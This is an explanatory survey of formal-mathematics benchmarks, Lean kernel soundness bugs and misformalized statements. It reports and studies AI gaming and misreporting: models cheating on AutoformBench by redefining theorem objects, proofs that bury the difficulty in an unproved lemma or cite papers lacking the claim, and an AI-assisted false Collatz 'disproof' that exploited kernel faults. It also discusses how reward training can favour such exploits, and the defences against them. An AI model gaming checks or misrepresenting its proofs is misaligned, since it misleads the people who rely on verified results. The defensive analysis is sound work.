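PutnamBench was a hard test until recently. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported solving all 672 problems by September 30, 2026. The benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper or smaller systems, but not the strongest ones.

The older miniF2F is easier than PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved up to 90 percent of miniF2F, but the January leaderboard lists it as solving only 86 of the 672 Putnam problems, with 184 attempts at each. miniF2F is therefore very unlikely to distinguish between the leading provers now. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also notes that some of miniF2F's formal statements differed from the original problems.

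Another weakness of competition problems is that their solutions are on the internet, and language models train on much of the internet before they are tested. This contamination through pre-training is harder to control than leakage within a library, where researchers decide which theorems the learner sees. Even a solution in English supplies the idea for a Lean proof, and finding the idea is often the hard part of a competition problem.

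### Open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues used two collections of open problems, which have no known solutions for a model to remember. One came from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of over 1,200 problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators, 353 of which had Lean statements at the time. The researchers ran their fuller system on all 353, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem, and it solved nine, or 2.5 percent. Experts on the team then checked that each Lean statement matched the original question.

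The nine results come from seven numbered problems, two of which had two parts each. Two of the nine results are for variants of the listed problems. Erdős and András Sárközy posed one of the two-part problems in 1970, and both parts had been open for 56 years. They concern how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones.

The other collection came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which records many conjectures about its sequences. The system proved 44 of 492, or 9 percent. A language model had written the Lean statements, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. The 44 include only proofs that passed a manual review of the statement and of whether the result was new. The 9 percent is not an estimate for OEIS conjectures in general, because a model had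 picked 500 from a pool of 2,649, partly because they seemed suitable for automated proving. *OEIS Open* (2026), which describes this selection, adds that some conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no system could score 100 percent.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the 344 failures. If every search had cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost nearly $12,000 each, including the failures.

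The researchers also tried the simple loop on the nine solved problems, with 100 separate attempts at each, and it solved all nine. The fuller system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, but the simple loop cost less on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple loop with smaller language models solved any. These results are good evidence that a strong general model with access to Lean's error messages can now do what recently took a specialised system. They don't show how the two systems compare in strength, because nobody ran the simple loop on the other 344 problems, and it might have solved some that the fuller system missed.

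An Erdős problem listed as "open" may already have a solution that the people who keep the list don't know about. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, and one of them, number 397, turned out to have been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. Even when the training data doesn't include a full solution, the literature may contain most of the argument. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum from repeating a published proof to combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and note that it can be hard to tell where a solution falls. They think a controlled benchmark fixes most faults of announced breakthroughs, such as undisclosed failures and costs, but not contamination.

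Their own benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652 for interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none. Bloom selected for difficulty, and the problems that AI had already solved were no longer available, so the low score doesn't indicate a decline since May. Because the other four systems all scored zero, the benchmark provides almost no information yet about how they compare, though it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

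### AutoformBench and the missing theory

AutoformBench lies between these extremes and separates current models well. Arnal and colleagues took 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, most of them university courses, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability. They chose theorems that go beyond what Mathlib covers directly. Mathematicians experienced in Lean wrote each formal statement, and another expert and the researchers reviewed it. The model receives the statement, the necessary definitions and the textbook proof, and may spend up to $200.

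| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 |

Of the tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models, 66 by Astra alone, and 59 by none. Astra failed only one task that another model solved. The same tasks thus seem to be hard for all the models, and the researchers saw little sign that any model specialised in a particular field. The ranking changes if cost matters. DeepSeek's whole run cost about $4,000, or $12 per task, and it was usually the cheapest on the tasks that every model solved.

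Arnal and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is missing groundwork. A textbook proof relies on definitions and minor results that its readers already know, but if Mathlib lacks them, the model has to write them in Lean first. In Astra's accepted solutions, this supporting material makes up 94 percent of the code that the proofs depend on, and the proofs of the graded theorems make up only 6 percent. The median solution has 20 extra lemmas and three extra definitions. The longer Astra's solution, the fewer models solved the task, with a correlation of −0.84.

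The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a long solution may just mean that the theorem is hard. It also leaves out the tasks that Astra failed. Another experiment, which reran two of the models without the textbook proofs, supports the conclusion more directly. Claude Opus 5 solved 200 tasks without the proofs and 204 with them, and Gemini solved 133 without them and 136 with them. These differences are small enough to be chance. If finding the mathematical argument had been the main difficulty, removing the proofs should have lowered the scores much more.

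The same result suggests that there is some contamination here. The sources are public, so the models may well have read these proofs in training. But they are unlikely to have seen a Lean version with all the groundwork, which is most of what the benchmark measures.

### A test graded by people

First Proof tests AI systems on proofs written in English, as most mathematicians write them. For the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems from mathematicians' own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The contributors first tried the problems on several models, under an arrangement that kept the AI companies from storing the text. The organisers dropped two candidates because the answer followed quickly from existing papers.

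Four systems had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, without human help. Thirty experts then graded the 39 solutions, two or three experts to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system was ProofCouncil, built by academics around GPT-5.5 Pro with help from other models.

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the system described in *ProofCouncil* (2026) scored six or seven out of ten. The exact score is still uncertain. *ProofCouncil*, the developers' own paper, analyses nine problems and counts six successes for their system and four for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. First Proof (2026) implies seven and five, since it describes later scores of nine and seven as two higher than in this round. A Lean benchmark could not produce this kind of disagreement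 about the same set of answers, because the kernel either accepts a file or doesn't.

Much depended on how referees distinguished minor from major revisions. The organisers told them to choose "minor" if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix the error that they would not need to see the correction. The rule is sensible, but two careful referees can apply it differently. Credit also caused trouble. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. One of them copied parts line by line, including the labels, and never cited the paper. Its proof still passed because the organisers had decided that bad citations alone could not fail a correct proof. Lean would also have accepted a borrowed argument, and people might not have noticed the borrowing.

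The problem on weighted sums of random variables was harder to judge. It asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Its contributors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that the full answer might be as hard as a famous conjecture. ProofCouncil did not prove it for that range but did for other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and passed. For a Lean benchmark, someone would have had to decide beforehand which result counted as the answer. Another problem asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, which is even harder to state formally in advance. People can grade such questions and give credit for a good answer that nobody expected.

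The two kinds of test also use human work differently:

| | AutoformBench | First Proof, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 341 | 10 |
| Attempts graded | 3,069 | 39 |
| Average computing cost per attempt | $41 | $12 to $480, depending on the system |
| Human work | Writing and reviewing the statements | Writing and solving the problems, then refereeing every answer |
| Fields | Those that Mathlib can express | Any with willing experts |

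Once the statements are ready, a Lean benchmark can grade another model, or a thousand more attempts, with almost no human work. First Proof's main grading session took 30 referees two days. At that pace, they would need about 157 days to grade AutoformBench's 3,069 attempts. First Proof also publishes its problems and solutions after each round, so it needs new ones for the next.

Ten problems also give a very imprecise score. If they were a random sample of research problems, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 40 to 89 percent. For Astra's 281 out of 341, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

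A proof written in English can have a gap that Lean would catch. First Proof's referees found that the systems often worked through routine steps in detail and then rushed the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claim. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw almost the same behaviour in their failed Erdős runs, where the model would put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma or describe an invented lemma as a known result. Those proofs did not count because they still contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, whereas in First Proof an expert had to find the gap.

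In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof added negative scores to discourage wrong answers. ProofCouncil, now built mainly around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and Astra alone solved seven for $36. The problems and scoring had changed, so the rise since June is only a rough measure of progress. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none, although the same model had completed 165 of AutoformBench's tasks. The First Proof problems were probably harder, but Lean's error messages may also explain part of the difference, since in AutoformBench they showed Kimi K3 when a proof was wrong and it could try again.

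## Can the checker accept a proof of something false?

Every proof count so far relies on software to decide what is a proof. The count is right only if the translation preserves the meaning of the library's statements and the kernel rejects every invalid proof. Translations and kernels have both had faults. A learning system exploited a faulty translation as early as 2007. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and in the summer of 2026 AI models helped people find eight of these bugs in Lean's kernel and the software around it.

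### Faults in the translation

The countermodels for 625 of the 27,449 problems in Urban's first translation of the Mizar library, from 2003, showed that the translation had lost something the proofs needed. Urban and Vyskočil explain that Urban had aimed for a quick, mostly correct version and had exported some rarer constructions incompletely. These included Mizar's structure types, which describe objects, such as groups, that combine a set with operations on it.

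The number of faulty problems was probably higher than 625, because the prover, SPASS, had little time for each one.

A lost premise lowers the proof count but cannot lead to a false proof. A translation that makes a premise stronger than the original, however, may let a prover prove statements that don't follow from the library. If the premises contradict each other, no countermodel can reveal the fault, because no structure satisfies them all, and the only sign may be a suspiciously high score.

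This happened to MaLARea, the system that alternates between proving and learning. In an unpublished experiment in 2007, Urban ran it on problems from an early version of Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer. It quickly solved all of them, including some that were supposed to be hard. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, traced the success to a deliberate simplification in how the translation handled types.

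Leaving out types can make the premises contradict each other. Suppose a library has a type with only one element, u, and a theorem that every x of this type equals u. If the translation drops "of this type", the premise becomes "every x equals u". Then 0 and 1 both equal u, so 0 equals 1, which contradicts the library's theorem that 0 and 1 are different.

The simplification was reasonable for its original purpose. Shorter formulas are easier for provers, and Isabelle checks each proof they return and rejects the invalid ones. According to Urban and Vyskočil, the simplified translation typically gave more proofs than the sound one even after this check. But a score based only on the provers' results can include invalid proofs.

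### Why a reward for proofs favours faults

Urban and Vyskočil add that MaLARea exploited the contradiction even in problems where an ordinary search would have missed it. Contradictory premises can be used to prove any theorem. Once a prover had stumbled on the contradiction in one problem, the premises behind it entered the training data as a success, because nothing in the loop could distinguish such a proof from one that didn't rely on a contradiction. The learner then ranked those premises higher for similar problems, which led to more proofs of the same kind.

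Reinforcement learning that rewards a language model whenever the kernel accepts its proof can have the same effect. Suppose a model exploits a fault in the checker by chance once in 10,000 attempts. If it can already prove a theorem half the time, only about one reward in 5,000 comes from the fault, so training hardly reinforces the exploit, but if it cannot prove the theorem, every reward comes from the fault. The problem is therefore worst on the hardest theorems, where researchers are also most interested in a success.

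The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends Comparator, a stricter tool that rechecks a proof separately and confirms that it proves the intended formal statement.

It is not yet clear whether language models exploit kernel faults without being asked. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try it unprompted, "only publicity stunts". Arnal and colleagues described models cheating on their benchmark by redefining the objects in a theorem, but this doesn't require a kernel fault. For kernels, the argument from rewards is therefore still a prediction, though MaLARea shows that the mechanism is real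 and doesn't require a very capable system.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century.

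On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "False", which stands for a contradiction in Lean. The proof had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

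Two unrelated bugs let the proof through. The official kernel omitted a check when it processed a complicated kind of data type. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, in another part of the program. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in the official kernel, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

Kumar's proof fit two separate faults remarkably well, and it appeared soon after one of them became public. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that the timing could also be explained by models strong enough to find such a bug having only just become available. Some evidence supports this. Three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a different soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found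 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*.

The developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of Gopinathan's report. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered it, because the part of Lean that reads such files makes the missing check. Some people suggested restricting what users can send to the kernel by other routes, but De Moura rejected this because the kernel has to refuse invalid input by itself.

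### What AI testing found next

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes prompted by this search and the earlier reports. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Another fixed a possible soundness bug, two fixed faults with no known effect on soundness, and four added precautions.

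Only two of the five definite bugs could have affected people who used Comparator, because its separate recheck of the exported proof caught the other three. For benchmarks, a researcher who only runs Lean on a model's files therefore has much less protection than one who exports the finished proof and checks it elsewhere.

Selsam then found three more soundness bugs with OpenAI's internal models, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes the repairs. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime bug could lead to a proof of False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to have affected the theorems in Mathlib.

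### A kernel with a proof of consistency

Fixing bugs one at a time does not show how many remain. A stronger remedy is to prove that a kernel can never accept a contradiction. In October 2026, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command runs all of them on a project, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects damaged memory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

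"Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type to an element of the set. Lean treats statements as types and proofs as expressions, so a proof of a statement corresponds to an element of the statement's set. The statement False corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

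The proof of consistency makes one mathematical assumption, that the set theory containing the model is itself consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro established how strong the assumption must be by showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent when extended with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations on sets. Most set theorists regard them as a mild addition.

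Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, have since proved that a statement about whole numbers, or sets of whole numbers, can be proved in Lean if and only if it can be proved in this extended set theory. A mathematician who accepts the set theory can therefore accept what Lean's logic proves about whole numbers, including any genuine solution to the Collatz problem.

The proof also has a practical weakness, because Lean's official kernel checked it, and faults in that kernel had made con-leche necessary. But the proof's conclusion could be false only if con-leche contained a soundness bug and the proof depended on a fault in the official kernel. This would be very unlikely to happen by accident, since all the faults found that summer required unusual, deliberately constructed input. Other kernels can also recheck the proof.

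The other assumption is that the computer runs con-leche as written. Nobody has proved Lean's compiler and runtime correct, and Selsam's memory bug shows that a fault there can be enough to make a checker accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Both checkers would probably accept a false proof only if the supporting software for Lean and Rust had similar faults.

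Breitner first tried to certify each accepted theorem separately, without any proof about the checker as a whole. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step with a proof in a small system of set theory. After a few weeks the program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. A proof about the checker itself avoids this work because it doesn't have to be repeated for each theorem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

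A similar project, Carneiro's lean4lean, has been under way for several years. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a kernel that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one, and gives partial proofs that it is correct. In the Collatz case, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, in a part that the proofs did not yet cover. De Moura expects that trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the bug.

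### Paulson's objection to second checkers

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. He writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker detected a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. In the Collatz case, nanoda also accepted the faulty proof.

Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel than Lean's, which has built-in rules for complicated data types. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, the software constructs such types from a few basic principles, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. A mistake in the construction code may stop it from working, but it cannot introduce a contradiction. These systems also don't need to store whole proofs for another program to check, which saves a lot of memory. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and thinks HOL Light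 and HOL4 have had fewer.

He published this on July 30, five days after the "disproof" appeared. Two days later, de Moura reported that Selsam's search had found further mistakes in the official kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. The table adds the results from September.

| Fault in Lean's official software | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The Collatz bug | An outdated version accepted the false proof |
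| Six mistakes that Selsam reported by August 1 | Nanoda caught all six |
| September: a fault in how the kernel reused earlier results | Nanoda rejected two false proofs |
| September: a missing check | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| September: the memory bug | Nanoda was unaffected |

De Moura's evidence from August is a little weaker than it sounds, because only three of the six mistakes were definite soundness bugs, and only one of those could have affected users of Comparator. The September results are a more direct answer to Paulson. An OpenAI agent constructed two different proofs of False that exploited one of the official kernel's bugs, and nanoda rejected both. Paulson had not been aware of any such cases, though these came from a deliberate test and not from a false theorem that anyone had believed.

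But nanoda missed one of the two September bugs that were in the kernel itself. So adding a second checker helps, but adding only one is not enough. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel also still holds, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of built-in rule he would remove. De Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean. The two remedies work well together, because a simpler kernel is easier to write a second time.

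### When agreement between checkers means less

A false theorem gets through two checkers only if both accept it. For two kernels A and B, the chance of this is

P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A does).

Suppose two kernels, A and B, each accept one in 1,000 false proofs (the numbers here are invented). If their faults are unrelated, both accept one in a million. But if they share some faults, so that B accepts one in 20 of the false proofs that A accepts, both accept one in 20,000. Adding the second kernel then reduces accepted false proofs by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000.

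The most obvious reason for two checkers to share a fault is that they share code. Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official kernel, and the project's page, *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz bug confirmed this. But lean4lean probably doesn't have the September bug that got past nanoda, so a program's origins are only a rough guide to its faults.

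Separately written kernels may still use the same supporting software. Lean 4.34.0, for example, requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. Any two kernels that relied on an old version could make the same mistake. Kernels also implement the same logic. If that logic contained a contradiction, every kernel that followed the rules correctly would accept a proof of False, so checking a proof with all 36 kernels now in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, would be no safer than checking it with one. The con-leche proof covers this possibility, which testing more kernels could not.

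The calculation above also assumes that false proofs arise by accident. A system that searches for proofs that both kernels accept can look for a combination of faults, as in the Collatz proof. Training could have the same effect if developers rewarded the system only when both kernels accepted a proof. It therefore seems wise to keep at least one kernel out of training and use it only for the final score, just as researchers hold out a set of theorems.

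Mizar's proofs have had a more independent check than a second Lean kernel provides. A second kernel reads the same detailed proof as the first and applies the same rules. Urban and Vyskočil describe an experiment in which a program called GDV checked the overall structure of Mizar proofs, and automated provers then searched for their own proof of every step. The provers verified 99.8 percent of the steps in the 252 problems of the MPTP Challenge. The remaining steps were not necessarily wrong, since the provers may only have run out of time.

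However, this check depended on the translation from Mizar. If the translated premises had contained a contradiction, the provers could have confirmed any step, right or wrong. One of them, MaLARea, had already used a contradiction effectively. The experiment is therefore good evidence against errors in Mizar's own checker if the translation was sound.

### The cost of checking again

Rechecking used to be easy because people wrote formal proofs slowly, but AI systems now write very long ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales reports took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines, about five times as long as Mathlib. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes what happened when Anthropic asked the blogger to look at the proof. The blogger's own computer quickly ran out of memory, but the proof compiled on a machine with 96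 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic temporarily provided.

Few readers have a machine like that, so most have to rely on those who do. This is still better than relying on the company that produced the proof. The blogger had refused to vouch for anything until the files compiled.

By October, de Moura was warning that Lean's method for outside kernels, which is to export a whole project and check it from the beginning, does not scale to projects of this size. A month later, the method worked on a larger one. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that is 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that nanoda accepted the exported proof in just under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized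 Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the check on university servers, where nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations without an error.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages had all accepted it. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the Collatz "disproof", which had passed only two kernels, one of them out of date and neither of which had a proof of consistency.

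Claude was involved in almost every stage. It found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. This overlap is less worrying than it would be with ordinary reviewers, because Bailey's nanoda has a different origin, con-leche has its own machine-checked proof, and dozens of people compiled the files and got the same export.

Rechecking benchmark results usually takes little extra work. Only accepted proofs need a second check, since a soundness bug can make a failed attempt count as a success but not the reverse. On AutoformBench, 1,700 of the 3,069 attempts needed one.

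Large libraries are harder to check. De Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. At the speed of Sutherland's run, nanoda would need about 27 hours to check a billion lines, which is tolerable for a single check but not after every change. Memory may be a tighter limit than time, as it was for the Fermat proof. De Moura wants more compact export files and outside checkers that can recheck just the changed parts of a library.

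## Does the formal statement say what was intended?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every kernel that the Lean community reported trying. But a kernel checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. If it doesn't, it is a misformalization, which running more kernels would not detect. Auditors of well-known benchmarks have found faults in as few as one in seven statements and as many as more than half.

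### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, from the third power up, add up to another number raised to that power. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance. In words, it reads:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

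This slip would do little damage in a benchmark beyond wasting time, since no prover could prove the statement. A slip can also make a hard problem trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes one in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. To express that N was the smallest period of a sequence, the Lean statement assumed that no natural number below N was a period. But zero is below N, and every sequence repeats with period 0, so the assumption was contradictory. A prover could derive the conclusion from it without doing any combinatorics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

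Lean's arithmetic can cause similar mistakes. Every operation has to return some value, so 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and any number divided by 0 is 0. Someone who writes "n − 1" and forgets the case n = 0 may have stated a different theorem from the one they intended.

The Fermat example comes from a guide for people who hear that a proof "is checked in Lean". The blogger advises them to ask first whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. Compiling the largest proofs takes a computer that few people have, and it doesn't show that the two statements match. For a short statement like Fermat's, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually check the match in a minute.

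### OpenAI's 722 papers

The first question became urgent on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model. According to the Xena blog, about 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. It seemed to the blogger that OpenAI published the papers before some of the formalizations were complete.

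Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. OpenAI presents the paper as a proof of the conjecture in full generality. But the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The blogger calls this corollary impressive, but it is not the headline result.

So at most about 252 of the papers, or 35 percent, have Lean code for their main theorem, and even this assumes that the other formal statements are faithful. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted by problem instead of by paper and found complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of 372 problems. They noted that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. In mid-November the Xena blogger wrote that people had still not checked this for many of the papers, but saw no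 reason to expect failures.

The Lean code is still valuable. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none had Lean code.

### When the statement itself runs to thousands of lines

Some theorems are much harder to state than Fermat's. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. They include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, because Mathlib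 does not define those groups yet. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

The blogger considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But a definition that was too broad, and let in groups that don't belong, would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, a definition that every group satisfied would make the whole classification trivial. A reader therefore still has to check that the definitions aren't too broad.

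Theorems already in a formal library largely escape this problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) uses Mathlib's definitions wherever possible because the community has reviewed them. Library definitions are also tested through use. Hundreds of later theorems may rely on a definition, and if it were wrong, some of the expected ones would probably have turned out to be unprovable. A definition written for a single benchmark problem has not been tested in this way.

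In the older Mizar experiments, researchers also made a more modest claim, that the prover had proved a formal statement as it stands in the library. They did not need to show that the statement matched one in a textbook, although the translation from Mizar to the prover's language still had to be right. With a competition problem or a famous conjecture, researchers care about the original claim, and the Lean version is only a stand-in for it.

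### What auditors have found

The table shows four audits. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) covers the competition problems in miniF2F. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) covers ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, started at Google DeepMind, of research-level statements and includes an audit of a fixed sample. Browning and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, AnnalsChallenge, from the main theorems of 50 papers in a leading journal.

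| Benchmark | Statements | Faulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Over 300 | Ospanov and colleagues |
| ProofNet | 371 | 118 | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* |
| Formal Conjectures, fixed sample | 100 | 14 | *Formal Conjectures* |
| AnnalsChallenge, before release | 50 | 11 | Browning and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the auditors counted different things as faults. The miniF2F figure is high partly because it includes simplifications, such as a Lean statement that gives the answer students were asked to find. Only 16 of the 488 statements were impossible to prove. In the Formal Conjectures sample, seven of the 14 faulty statements were about as hard as the intended problems, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

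Most faults are translation errors. The Formal Conjectures team classified 291 faults they had fixed, and in 252 of them a person or program had mistranslated a clear source into Lean. In another 23, the source relied on an unstated convention. In one problem, for example, experts would read "subgraph" as "induced subgraph", which keeps every link between the chosen points. Without that restriction, the problem is trivial. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes in the same repository by October 2026, though that figure may include repeated repairs of one statement.

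In the remaining 16 cases the fault was in the source. Erdős Problem 728 is the best-known example. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof found by the AI system Aristotle. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. A new proof two days later removed the doubt. Browning and colleagues could write to living authors when a statement was unclear, but that was not possible with Erdős, who died in 1996.

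Even theorems published in a top journal have such gaps. Seven of the 50 *Annals* papers left out an assumption without which the theorem is false, though nearly all the omissions were trivial. In one paper, the main inequality contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which makes the logarithm 0 and the inequality false. The authors must have meant the quantity to be at least 2. Human readers supply such a condition without noticing, but a Lean statement has to include it.

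### Scores before and after correction

Misformalizations can lower a score by making a statement unprovable, or raise it by weakening the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports a small test of the first effect on 20 provably defective statements. Two language models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

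The second effect was much larger on miniF2F. Ospanov and colleagues tested five provers on the original statements and a corrected version, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Original test set | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% |
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 65.2% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% |

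The best prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved eight of 13 test problems that had been unprovable before, but it lost more than eight problems that had been too easy. On the 45 test problems that the original had simplified most, its total fell from 42 to 36, and the weakest prover's fell from 21 to 10.

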